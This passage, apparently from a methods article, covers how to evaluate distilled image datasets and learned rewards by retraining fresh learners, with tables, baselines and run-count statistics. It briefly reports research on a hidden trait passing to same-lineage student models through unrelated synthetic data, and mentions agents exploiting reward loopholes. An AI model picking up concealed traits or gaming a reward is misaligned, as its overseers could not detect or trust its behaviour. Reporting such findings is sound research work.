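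Some newer methods reduce the teacher's influence on the images. RDED, from *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (2023), stitches together patches of real photographs that the teacher selects. *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents D³HR, which generates images with a pretrained diffusion model and uses the teacher only to label them.

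### The CIFAR-10 test

A common test uses ten synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The source network is usually a small ConvNet with three blocks of convolution, normalization, ReLU and pooling. Researchers train new networks from scratch on the hundred images and measure their accuracy on real test photographs. The table compares three methods from 2022 or earlier, including DSA, a form of gradient matching. The FRePo results come from Zhou and colleagues, and the others from Cazenavette and colleagues.

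| Method | ConvNet | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 52.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 35.9% |
| MTT | 64.3% | 46.4% | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| FRePo | 65.5% | 57.7% | 59.4% | 61.9% |

MTT's accuracy fell by 18 points on ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections, and by 30 points on AlexNet, an older convolutional design. Yet Cazenavette and colleagues wrote that their images "do not seem to suffer from much over-fitting to that model". They had compared MTT with other methods on each network, and it did well on all of them except AlexNet, but that comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a method loses when it moves to a new network.

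MTT's lead over DSA also depended on the network. It was 12 points on the ConvNet and 4 on ResNet, but on AlexNet DSA was slightly ahead, by a margin within the noise. The ConvNet results alone would have been a poor guide for someone planning to train AlexNet.

FRePo lost only 8 points on ResNet and 4 on AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues used a wider ConvNet than the other methods did, so FRePo's scores are not strictly comparable with the others in the table, but its drops are still much smaller than theirs.

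An architecture's name does not fully specify a learner. Cazenavette and colleagues reported 24.4% for KIP's images on AlexNet, while Zhou and colleagues measured 57.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the initialization or settings such as the learning rate may explain the difference. *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (Zhong and Liu, 2023) reports 56.9% for MTT's images on AlexNet instead of 34.2%, so the drop from switching to AlexNet is 7 points rather than 30. Its test networks include normalization layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe AlexNet as having none. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap.

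### ImageNet and vision transformers

Recent methods work on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Ma and colleagues used a ResNet18 teacher to distill 50 images per class, about 4% of the full set. A new ResNet18 trained on these images reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 69.8% when trained on all the real data. The much larger ResNet101 reached 65.2% when trained on the distilled images.

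These two results suggest that the distilled images transfer well to ResNets, but DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, reached only 37.3%. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with the distilled images, because vision transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks such as ResNets. Separating the effect of the images from that of the architecture requires knowing DeiT-Ti's accuracy when trained on 50 random real photographs per class, as a floor, and on the full dataset, as a ceiling.

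### The matching teacher is not always the best

Most studies use one source network and several test networks, so they can't show whether a test network that does poorly is a bad match for the source or learns badly from any small dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of six teachers and six students on ImageNet-1K, with ten images per class. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on D³HR's images, with matching pairs in bold.

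| Student | ResNet-18 teacher | EfficientNet-B0 teacher | MobileNet-V2 teacher | ShuffleNet-V2 teacher | VGG-11 teacher | DeiT-tiny teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | **44.2%** | 30.6% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 38.3% | 28.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.3% | **42.0%** | 54.0% | 56.3% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.4% | 31.8% | **46.4%** | 50.0% | 37.8% | 26.5% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 37.2% | 25.8% | 38.5% | **44.1%** | 32.6% | 23.1% |
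| VGG-11 | 25.7% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 29.1% | **28.1%** | 15.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 17.1% | 14.8% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | **15.0%** |

ShuffleNet-V2, a compact convolutional network, was the best teacher for every student, and this was also true with RDED, where the teacher also selects the image patches. With RDED, MobileNet-V2 reached 33.8% as its own teacher and 48.2% with ShuffleNet-V2 as its teacher. EfficientNet-B0 was the best student with all six D³HR teachers but the second-worst teacher on average.

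A matching teacher seems to help somewhat, after accounting for each network's general quality. A simple prediction for each pair's score is the student's average times the teacher's average, divided by the average of the whole table. For VGG-11 taught by VGG-11, this gives 23.4%, and the actual score was 28.1%. All six matching pairs in the table scored above their predictions, by 5% to 23%. With RDED, five of the six did.

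D³HR's images do not depend on the teacher, so the differences between its columns come from the labels. MobileNet-V2 did worse than EfficientNet-B0 with every teacher, so the ten-point gap between them when EfficientNet-B0 was the teacher is weak evidence of a mismatch between the two. A study that tested only that teacher would have found the gap but lacked the comparisons needed to interpret it.

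### Why distilled images overfit an architecture

Researchers call the loss of accuracy on other networks architecture overfitting. They have proposed several causes, which can operate together.

One explanation is that adjusting pixels directly produces fine patterns that only the source architecture can use. Lei and Tao report this view in their survey, and *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* links the noise-like appearance of many distilled images to poor transfer. Xia, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, provide more direct evidence. They passed finished MTT images of cats, ten per class, through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Accuracy on the source ConvNet fell from 37.1% to 31.6%, but the average on architectures not used in distillation rose from 16.1% to 21.8%. Refining the images further with a diffusion model lowered accuracy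 on the ConvNet to 28.3% and raised the average on the other architectures to 26.7%.

The opposite changes in the two scores suggest that the filter removed patterns that helped the ConvNet and hindered the others, since simply removing information should have lowered both scores. However, the diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet, from which the cat images came, so it could also have added useful information. A control experiment on fruit images suggests that added information is only part of the explanation. When Xia and colleagues put random real photographs through the same process, accuracy on the unseen architectures rose from 19.6% to 21.7%, compared with a rise from 18.9% to 29.8% for distilled images. Before this processing, the distilled images had trained these networks no better than the random photographs had.

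Normalization is another cause. DSA, MTT and a distribution-matching method called DM all distill their images with a ConvNet that uses instance normalization, which rescales the features of each image separately. When Zhou and colleagues tested the images on a ConvNet without normalization, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 36.4% for DSA, from 64.4% to 41.6% for MTT and from 49.2% to 35.2% for DM. These drops equal most of the accuracy that the same methods lost on AlexNet. The type of normalization also mattered. On ResNet, MTT's images gave 49.2% accuracy with the default normalization and 42.9% with batch normalization.

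A ConvNet without normalization can learn from a hundred images, since one trained on FRePo's hundred distilled images scored 65.5%. FRePo uses batch normalization during distillation but none in its standard evaluation, so its usual score already comes from a different learner than the one used for distillation.

The size of the new network also matters, because large networks overfit small datasets of any kind. Zhong and Liu compared a three-layer ConvNet with the much deeper ResNet50. ResNet50 was 4.9 points behind when trained on 100 random real images, 18.6 points behind on 100 FRePo images, and 35.5 points behind on 100 MTT images. Size alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap on the distilled images.

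The gap between architectures shrinks with more images and can even reverse. On DATM's images, ResNet50 trailed the ConvNet by 29.4 points at ten images per class and by 15.6 at 50, but led by 3.3 at 500. A transfer result at one dataset size may therefore be a poor guide to results at another.

Zhong and Liu also raised ResNet50's accuracy on the same MTT images from 28.1% to 63.8% by changing only how they built and trained it. They randomly skipped layers during training, changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the image augmentation, and trained ResNet50 to imitate a ConvNet trained on the same images. ResNet50 could clearly learn more from the images than the first result suggested. But imitating the ConvNet brings the source architecture back into the training. Without that step, accuracy was 47.5%, which is a fairer estimate of what ResNet50 can learn from the images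 alone.

Finally, the images may work only for a narrow range of weights, like the images Wang and colleagues made for one set of starting weights. FRePo's pool of networks is meant to prevent this, and its images transferred better than MTT's, even though the pool contained only one architecture. But FRePo also differs from MTT in its objective, network width and normalization, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the pool contributed. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other architectures to the pool but warn that this could make training unstable.

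### Optimizer, learning rate and batch size

A distilled dataset may also depend on the optimizer. MTT uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) during distillation, which changes each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. Adam rescales each weight's update according to that weight's past gradients, so the same images will move a network along a different path, even from the same starting weights.

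*GIFT* (2024) calls a dataset's ability to work with different optimizers "cross-optimizer generalization" and argues that researchers should test for it. *Flexible Dataset Distillation* (2020) had already noted that existing distilled datasets were not general enough for off-the-shelf learning algorithms, and proposed learning labels for a few real images instead of learning the images.

Direct evidence is much weaker for optimizers than for architectures. Zhou and colleagues argue that FRePo's images should not depend on the learning algorithm, because the method updates the images without differentiating through the network's training steps. This argument from the design is reasonable, but the features that shape the images still come from the pool of networks, which are trained with Adam.

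When Zhong and Liu replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a newer optimizer called Lion, ResNet18's accuracy on FRePo's images rose by 2.9 points. Lion worked better in their setup, which also included skipped layers and imitation of the ConvNet, but this doesn't show that the images favour one optimizer, because Lion might have helped just as much on real photographs. A proper test would train the source architecture with both optimizers, on the distilled images and on real ones, and check whether the difference between optimizers changes.

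The learning rate needs separate attention because it is sometimes part of the signal. MTT learns a learning rate along with the images, and different values of $N$ and $M$ lead to different rates. Zhong and Liu found that the published files contained the images but not the final learned rates, so they used the initial rates in their baseline runs. Anyone who retrains on the images alone is therefore testing an incomplete signal. A learned rate for SGD has no direct equivalent in Adam, so anyone who switches optimizers should choose a new rate, because a bad result could otherwise be due to the wrong rate.

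Batch size could matter most for methods that match batch-normalization statistics. Ma and colleagues write that these methods typically optimize a batch with as many images as there are classes, matching its mean and variance to the teacher's stored averages. A new network that trains on smaller or differently composed batches will see different statistics. This is a reason to test batch size on its own, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

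### Synthetic text for language models

Developers also train language models on text that other models write. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained five base models on answers from twenty models in *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, and found that larger and stronger models were not necessarily better teachers for smaller ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from larger teachers, and did better with shorter, simpler reasoning.

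The cause is probably different from that of architecture overfitting in images, because nobody adjusted this text to suit a particular student's gradients. The text may be too difficult for a small model, or too unlike what the model would write itself.

A student's lineage can also matter. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, developed a stronger preference for owls, although the data never mentioned them. The researchers did not see this effect when the two models had different base models. A test of synthetic text therefore needs students from the same lineage as the model that wrote it, as well as students from other lineages. Students from other lineages show whether the useful content transfers, but they may not reveal an unwanted trait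 that a student from the same lineage would pick up.

### A rule for choosing learners

The basic rule is to change one factor at a time, include at least one very different design, and keep some learners out of development. For an image dataset distilled with a small ConvNet, a reasonable set would be:

1. fresh copies of the source learner, to provide the baseline;
2. the same network with different normalization or none;
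3. a deeper or wider network from the same family;
4. a distant design, such as a vision transformer;
5. the source network with another optimizer and a newly chosen learning rate;
6. at least one learner that nobody trains on the signal until the signal is final.

Changing one factor at a time makes a failure easier to explain. AlexNet differs from the source ConvNet in several ways, so MTT's 30-point drop on AlexNet could not be traced to any one of them. The result on the ConvNet without normalization suggested that missing normalization was a possible cause. But changing one factor at a time can miss important effects of combined changes, and some factors can't be changed alone. Transformers, for example, usually train poorly with plain SGD. If a transformer needs Adam, the source ConvNet should also be trained with Adam, so that the two networks differ only in architecture.

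Including a learner with a very different design guards against testing only on similar learners. If Ma and colleagues had tested only ResNets, their ImageNet results would have looked like nearly complete success.

Their CIFAR-10 results show why some learners should be held out while a method is being developed. They chose their method's settings using ResNet18 as both teacher and student, with ten images per class. On ResNet18, their method was 6.3 points more accurate than the earlier method they built on. Accuracy also rose on ShuffleNetV2 and ResNet50, but it fell by 1.7 points on MobileNetV2, 2.0 on DenseNet121 and 1.4 on ResNet101. On CIFAR-100, all six networks improved. The gain on ResNet18 therefore did not reliably predict gains on the other networks.

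A network can stop being held out even if it was never used to make the distilled images. If researchers repeatedly check a vision transformer's accuracy and keep whichever version of the dataset does best, they have selected the dataset to suit that transformer. They can still use it to guide development, but they need another learner for the final test. They should also tune every learner a similar amount, on real validation images separate from the test set, because an untuned network's low accuracy can be mistaken for the dataset's failure to transfer.

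The same rule applies to learned rewards. In HalfCheetah, experimenters could test a larger network and PPO separately, and also test the two together, but only once the reward is final.

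## Baselines that separate the signal from the training recipe

A better training recipe can raise a retraining score even if the signal stays the same, so two people can train the same network on the same distilled images and get very different accuracies. The recipe covers the number of epochs, batch size, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, label type, and augmentation (random crops, flips and other changes to the images during training).

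New distillation methods have often come with new training recipes. *DD-Ranking* (2025), a benchmark for distilled datasets, lists the recipes of 13 methods. MTT trains its test networks for 1,000 epochs with SGD, batches of 256 images and hard labels, which name one class each. SRe²L trains for 300 epochs with AdamW, batches of 1,024 and soft labels, which give a probability for each class. EDC, a successor to SRe²L, uses batches of 100 and takes its labels from several teachers. If EDC scores higher than SRe²L, its images may be better, but the smaller batches and extra teachers could also explain the difference.

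### Soft labels and augmentation

Soft labels carry information that the images lack. The teacher has usually trained on the entire real dataset, and the student can learn from its probabilities which classes resemble each other. SRe²L and its successors also use the teacher to relabel an image each time augmentation changes it, so a single image can have 300 labels after 300 epochs. *Hard Labels In!* (2026) reports that storing these labels can take 30 to 40 times as much space as the images. The number of images per class may therefore greatly understate a dataset's size.

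One control is to give soft labels to random real images. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, found that on ImageNet-1K these images worked about as well as the leading distillation methods. *DD-Ranking* repeats the comparison using each method's own training recipe. With ten images per class on ImageNet-1K, random real images beat the distilled images of all seven methods, by 0.4 points for EDC to 15.6 for SRe²L. The same was true at 50 images per class. At one image per class, only RDED beat the random images, by 1.6 points. Even random noise with soft labels trained networks to accuracies well above chance.

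Augmentation has a large effect too. Without it, the accuracy from training on RDED's ten images per class fell from 42.0% to 15.3%, and the accuracy from training on EDC's fell from 48.6% to 12.5%. This reversed their ranking, from EDC leading by 6.6 points to RDED leading by 2.8. Part of each drop probably comes from losing some of the benefit of soft labels, because without augmentation the teacher gives each image the same label in every epoch.

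### The DD-Ranking metrics

The benchmark replaces raw accuracy with differences from two reference runs. Hard label recovery (HLR) compares the distilled images with the full real dataset, using hard labels for both:

$$\text{HLR} = \text{acc}_{\text{real, hard}} - \text{acc}_{\text{distilled, hard}}$$

Despite the name, a lower value is better. Improvement over random (IOR) compares the distilled images with the same number of random real images, using the method's own recipe and type of label for both:

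$$\text{IOR} = \text{acc}_{\text{distilled}} - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}$$

The label-robust score (LRS) combines the two with a weight $\lambda$ and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \lambda\,\text{IOR} - (1-\lambda)\,\text{HLR}, \qquad \text{LRS} = \frac{e^{\alpha} - e^{-1}}{e - e^{-1}}$$

On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, MTT has an HLR of 23.7 points and an IOR of 30.9. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $\alpha = 0.5 \times 0.309 - 0.5 \times 0.237 = 0.036$ and a score of about 28%. SRe²L has an HLR of 67.8 and an IOR of −5.7, which give $\alpha = -0.3675$ and a score of about 14%.

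A score of 28% is better than it may look because the practical range of LRS is narrow. Random images with hard labels would score about 17%, and a perfect distilled dataset about 40%. MTT uses hard labels, so both of its differences use the same accuracy and add up to the gap between random images and the full dataset: 23.7 + 30.9 = 54.6 points. MTT covers 30.9 of those points, or 57%, which is its normalized score with random images as the floor and the full dataset as the ceiling.

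In its robustness check, *DD-Ranking* reports that the scores of six methods changed little across four network architectures. Some of this stability comes from the narrow range of the LRS. For a hard-label method, a ten-point change in accuracy relative to fixed reference runs moves the LRS by only about four points.

### The choice of weight

The formula does not determine $\lambda$. The NUS HPC-AI Lab, which hosts the benchmark's documentation, sets it to 0.5 on the leaderboard so that both parts count equally, but users can change it.

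For hard-label methods the choice hardly matters. If $V$ is the accuracy on the distilled images, $F$ the accuracy on random images and $C$ the accuracy on the full dataset, then

$$\alpha = \lambda(V-F) - (1-\lambda)(C-V) = V - \lambda F - (1-\lambda)C.$$

On CIFAR-10, $F$ and $C$ are about 55 points apart for all five hard-label methods, so changing the weight moves their scores by about the same amount and does not change their order.

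The weight matters more for methods with soft labels, because their HLR and IOR come from different training runs. DATM, which learns soft labels along with its images, has an HLR of 26.8 and an IOR of 35.1. At the default weight it scores 28.7%, slightly above MTT's 28.4%, but MTT scores higher at any weight below about 0.42. SRe²L is worse than MTT on both HLR and IOR, so it scores lower at every weight.

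It is safer to report both parts and trust only rankings that hold for every weight. Someone who plans to train with a method's soft labels should care mostly about IOR, and someone who will receive only images and class names should care mostly about HLR. HLR also discards part of DATM's signal, because DATM's distilled dataset includes learned labels as well as images.

Reporting both HLR and IOR also makes errors easier to find. For RDED on ImageNet-1K with 50 images per class, the published LRS is 22.9%, the highest in its column. But computing LRS from the published HLR of 39.8 and IOR of −3.6 gives 18.6%, which would put RDED slightly behind EDC.

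The augmentation-robust score (ARS) measures the lead over random images twice, with and without augmentation:

$$\beta = \gamma\,\text{IOR}_{\text{aug}} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{IOR}_{\text{no aug}}$$

A similar rescaling turns $\beta$ into the final score, and the default $\gamma$ is again 0.5. A dataset that only matches random images scores about 27%. On ImageNet-1K with ten images per class, RDED's images were 5.6 points better than random images without augmentation and 0.6 points worse with it, for a score of 28%. SRe²L's images were worse than random images in both cases and scored 23%. Averaging the two cases hides the most useful result for RDED, that its advantage disappears with the augmentation people use in practice.

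### One recipe for every method

In *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one training recipe for all methods instead of adjusting the baseline to each recipe. They trained each ResNet-18 for 400 epochs with a batch size of 50, RDED's augmentation and soft labels from a single ResNet-18 teacher. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-1K with ten images per class. The first five methods adjust pixels, Minimax and D⁴M generate images with diffusion models, and RDED combines patches of real photographs.

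| Method | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy with the common recipe |
|---|---|---|
| SRe²L | 21.3% | 40.2% |
| CDA | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| G-VBSM | 31.4% | 41.5% |
| DWA | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| EDC | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| Minimax | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| D⁴M | 27.9% | 45.4% |
| RDED | 42.0% | 46.3% |

The difference between the best and worst methods fell from 27.3 points to 6.7. The order changed much less. EDC stayed first and SRe²L last, and the largest move was D⁴M's rise from seventh to fourth. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The differences reported in the original papers were therefore too large, but the order was mostly right. EDC's lead over RDED is now only 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

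Zhong and colleagues also added the parts of the recipe one at a time. Accuracy with SRe²L's images was 26.6% with a simplified recipe, 35.2% after a change of batch size, 38.3% with RDED's augmentation and 40.2% with a different learning-rate schedule. These changes added 13.6 points with no change to the images. RDED gained 15.4 points from the same changes.

However, a common recipe can favor some methods over others. This one replaced EDC's several teachers with one, which may be why EDC was the only method whose accuracy fell. At one image per class, labels from several teachers raised RDED's accuracy from 7.6% to 15.6%. Such labels are part of the signal if they come with the dataset, and removing them then tests less than the full method. But if each user has to produce them, they are part of the recipe and every method should get them.

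Random real images also did well with the common recipe. At 50 images per class they reached 61.8%, compared with 60.4% for the best distilled set, and they also beat every distilled set at 100. At ten per class they reached 45.8%, behind EDC and RDED, and 0.1 points behind Minimax. In *DD-Ranking*, by contrast, random images beat every method at that size.

### Why the differences became so small

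Zhong and colleagues conclude that the differences between methods come mainly from inconsistent training recipes rather than image quality, and suggest more attention to how long each method takes to generate its images. But their shared recipe uses a new soft label for every augmented image, which may hide differences in quality between datasets.

Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, tested this possibility by training ResNet-18 on the same images with hard labels, with one fixed soft label per image, and with a new soft label for each augmented image. They also included sets of real images selected by difficulty, measured by how wrong a network's predictions were during training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-1K with 50 images per class.

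| Images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | Many soft labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe²L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| DWA | 8.3% | 28.4% | 53.3% |
| D⁴M | 21.6% | 44.3% | 58.1% |
| Minimax | 19.6% | 40.3% | 57.8% |
| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Random real images | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| Real images of the best difficulty | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Hardest real images | 7.0% | 44.1% | 58.2% |

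The hardest real images show the effect of the labels most clearly. As a training set, they were 21.5 points worse than random images with hard labels but just as good with many soft labels. RDED was ten points better than random images with hard labels but worse with either kind of soft label.

With many soft labels, accuracy depended mostly on the amount of training and very little on which images the network saw. The full dataset reached 62.5% with the same amount of training, so most of the sets were close to the ceiling and could not differ much. The effect also appeared with a MobileNet-V2 teacher and with a weaker ResNet-18 teacher. But the images still have to resemble real ones, and very small sets do worse. At ten images per class, all five distilled sets beat random images by 2 to 5 points under many soft labels.

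One soft label per image erased the advantage of MTT, an older method, over random images. On TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, ten MTT images per class gave 20.1% accuracy with hard labels, compared with 6.9% for random images. With one soft label per image from a teacher, both gave 26.1%.

Zhong and colleagues' hard-label results support this explanation. At 50 images per class, the eight methods ranged from 55.2% to 60.4% with soft labels and from 3.5% to 33.4% with hard labels. The images therefore differ a great deal, and the scores under the common recipe are close largely because of the soft labels. Dey and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using many soft labels to compare distilled datasets.

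The two studies disagree about Minimax. With hard labels and 50 images per class, Dey and colleagues found it nine points worse than random images, while Zhong and colleagues found it almost eight points better. Dey and colleagues tuned their training recipe for hard labels, whereas Zhong and colleagues switched to hard labels and kept their other settings. Even when both studies use hard labels, the result can depend on the rest of the recipe.

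Hard-label tests are also not always the right ones. A user with a good teacher and plenty of computing time will train with soft labels, and in that setting, at 50 images per class, random photographs work about as well as distilled images or better.

### Equal tuning for each learner

Measuring a random-image baseline for each learner shows how much of a drop in accuracy between learners is specific to the distilled images. The supplement to *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* reports this comparison for CIFAR-100 with hard labels. At 50 images per class, images distilled with MTT gave 46.3% accuracy on the source ConvNet and an average of 30.3% on three other networks, a drop of 16.0 points. Random real images gave 34.7% and 21.9%, a drop of 12.8 points, so only about three points of MTT's drop were specific to its images. At ten images per class, the drops were about 23 points for MTT and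 8 for random images, so most of MTT's drop was specific to its images.

A recipe that suits one learner can also create a transfer gap on another. Zhong and colleagues found that ResNet-18 did best with batches of 50, reaching 60.2% accuracy when trained on 50 D⁴M images per class. On the same images, MobileNet-V2 reached 39.9% with batches of 50 and 55.8% with batches of 100. Using batches of 50 for both networks would have widened the gap between them from about 4 points to about 20.

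A fair comparison therefore gives each signal the same tuning budget, not the same settings. For each learner, the experimenter tries the same number of settings, over the same range, with the floor, the tested signal and the ceiling, then chooses the best setting for each on validation data. Dey and colleagues tuned the hard-label recipe for both distilled and selected real images. *DD-Ranking* searches for a learning rate for random images with soft labels but treats the rate supplied with each distilled dataset as optimal. This is reasonable for the source learner, since the developers presumably tuned that rate, but the distilled images need their own search on a held-out learner.

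### Help from the source network

Some researchers reduce transfer gaps by changing how the new network trains. *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELF, a method that passes the distilled images through the source network and collects the features from that network's intermediate layers. These features serve as targets for the new network's own intermediate layers and also help train the layers that predict the class.

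When trained on ten images per class that MTT distilled from CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with instance normalization reached 44.7% accuracy without ELF and 55.1% with it. The source ConvNet scored 63.5%, so ELF reduced the gap between the two networks from 18.8 points to 8.4. A VGG11 gained 12.2 points. The gains were smaller on some other methods' images. On DSA's, the same ResNet18 went from 42.0% to 42.3%.

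Zhao, Zhang and colleagues seem to go too far when they describe the source network's features as free of the bias that makes distilled images hard to transfer. The features come from the architecture the images were made for, and the guidance pulls the new network towards that architecture. ELF shows that the images and the source network together can train a ResNet18 fairly well, but not that the images alone have become easier to transfer. If the source network was trained on the full dataset, its features would also add information from real images that the distilled set lacks.

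Zhong and Liu redesigned how networks are trained on MTT's distilled images. Their new optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation alone raised ResNet50's accuracy by 11.7 points and the ConvNet's by only 1.4. The gap between the networks fell by about ten points because the new recipe suited the larger one. With the full set of changes, which included training ResNet50 to imitate the ConvNet, ResNet50 also overtook the ConvNet when the training data were only 100 real photographs. The changes therefore help with small datasets in general, and a gain from them is weak evidence about distilled images.

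Such help is legitimate if future users will have it too. In that case, the source network is part of the signal, and its size should count towards the size of the dataset. The floor should get the same help. For ELF, this means guiding the new network with the source network's features on random real images.

### Floors and ceilings for learned rewards

When a new agent is trained on a frozen reward, its score depends on both the quality of the reward and the quality of the training recipe. To separate the two, one would train the same kind of agent on an uninformative reward, on the learned reward, and on the true reward, with the same number of steps and the same tuning budget each time. The uninformative reward would give the floor and the true reward the ceiling.

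Some of these baselines are already common in reward learning. Fu and colleagues trained agents on the true reward for comparison, and Vaidheeswaran and colleagues reported how often random moves reached the destination. The case for using an agent trained on an uninformative reward as a floor, and for equal tuning budgets, is inferred from the image experiments rather than from findings about rewards.

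A learned reward's normalized score depends on the floor, which is the score of an agent trained with an uninformative reward. Fu and colleagues' disabled ant scored 130 with the learned reward and 316 with the true one. The learned reward's normalized score would be 0.41 if the floor were 0, but only 0.14 if the floor were 100.

A reward of zero everywhere is the simplest baseline, but it may be too easy to beat. In a game where surviving longer usually means more points, an agent that gets +1 at every step may score well even though that reward contains no information about the game. A learned reward that encourages only survival would then look much better than a reward of zero but no better than a constant bonus. A frozen reward network with random weights is another option, though it needs several random draws because each one favours different behaviour. The experimenter should use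 the strongest trivial reward as the baseline, just as random photographs with soft labels are a better baseline than noise. Mu and colleagues' stage-number reward is a baseline of this kind.

The ceiling depends on how long the learner trains. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, the full ImageNet dataset gave accuracies of 41.9%, 62.5% and 65.9% when the network trained for as long as it would on 10, 50 and 100 images per class. Likewise, an agent trained on the true reward should train for as long as the agent trained on the learned reward. Its score is still not a strict maximum, because a learned reward can give more frequent feedback than the true one and produce a better agent in the same number of steps. A normalized score above 1 is therefore possible.

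Tuning is harder with rewards than with images, because choosing settings by the true return uses information that a later user may not have. An experimenter who chooses settings this way for the learned reward should do the same for the floor and ceiling, and the result is a best case. Choosing settings by the predicted return could favour agents that exploit loopholes, as in the failed Atari runs. Someone without the true reward could instead fix the settings in advance, using other tasks where it is known.

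If the new agent starts from a policy left over from reward learning, learns from demonstrations or receives a hand-written bonus, the baseline agent trained on the uninformative reward should get the same help.

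## How many runs, and how to read the results

A retraining test has two sources of randomness. Learning the signal again from new random weights gives a somewhat different signal, and training another learner on the same signal gives a somewhat different score. The runs are therefore nested, with learners grouped by the signal they were trained on. Learners in the same group share their signal's flaws, so five of them provide less information about the method than five learners each trained on a separately learned signal.

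Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, use the standard formula for such designs. They studied AI agents that wrote several programs for each research idea and ran each program with several random seeds, but the structure is the same. With $J$ signals and $K$ learners per signal, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_\ell^2}{JK},$$

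where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between signals and $\sigma_\ell$ the standard deviation between learners trained on one signal. Adding learners per signal shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the ceiling is 100 points above the floor, the standard deviation is 20 points between signals and 30 between learners, and there is enough compute for 50 retraining runs.

| Signals | Learners per signal | Standard error of the mean |
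|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 2 | 5.8 |

For ten signals the calculation is $\sqrt{400/10 + 900/50} = \sqrt{58} = 7.6$. Treating the 50 runs as independent would give $\sqrt{1300/50} = 5.1$, which is a third too small. Using 25 signals is more precise for the same number of retraining runs, but it requires learning 15 more signals.

In the ten-signal design, 50 runs carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. The reduction can be larger in real experiments. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors that AI agents write into their own memory, reports that 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analyses 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned five times. The pretraining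 seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two tasks and 13% on a third, so the 125 runs were equivalent to roughly 50 independent runs on each of the first two tasks and 82 on the third.

McKinney and colleagues plot 90% confidence bands for their ten-by-five HalfCheetah design but don't say whether the bands account for nesting. If they don't, the bands are probably too narrow.

The simplest correct analysis averages the learners' results for each signal and computes the interval from those averages. With ten signals, the 95% interval in the invented example is about ±17 points. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should resample whole signals rather than single runs. It also needs more than a few signals, because *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* warns that such intervals are unreliable with only three groups.

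### One signal or the method behind it

Training 50 learners on one signal can give a precise estimate for that signal, with a standard error of $30/\sqrt{50} = 4.2$ points. This is the right standard error for someone who plans to publish that particular dataset or reward. For a claim about the method that produced it, the right standard error is 20.4 points, which cannot be estimated from the 50 runs.

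*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured how much results varied in a language-model search scored on 120 tasks. The number of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repeats from one frozen set of starting material, compared with 2.24 across three fresh sets.

When learning a signal takes a lot of compute, researchers may be able to learn only one. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used about 616 GPU-hours to learn a single update rule, then froze it and trained five new agents with it on each of six human-designed games. On all six, the new agents had a higher mean score than agents trained with the untrained rule. Gaspard points out that one run of learning the rule can't establish how reliably the method produces a good one.

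Choosing the best of several signals widens the difference between the two claims. Ning and colleagues kept the program that scored best in development and compared it with newly written programs for the same idea. In their two settings, the chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 accuracy points on new data, but the newly written ones beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35.

### Why five runs are rarely enough

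In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted runs in the reinforcement learning papers at a large 2022 conference. Of the 18 papers that used a common set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) conclude that five runs almost never support a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when scores are heavily skewed.

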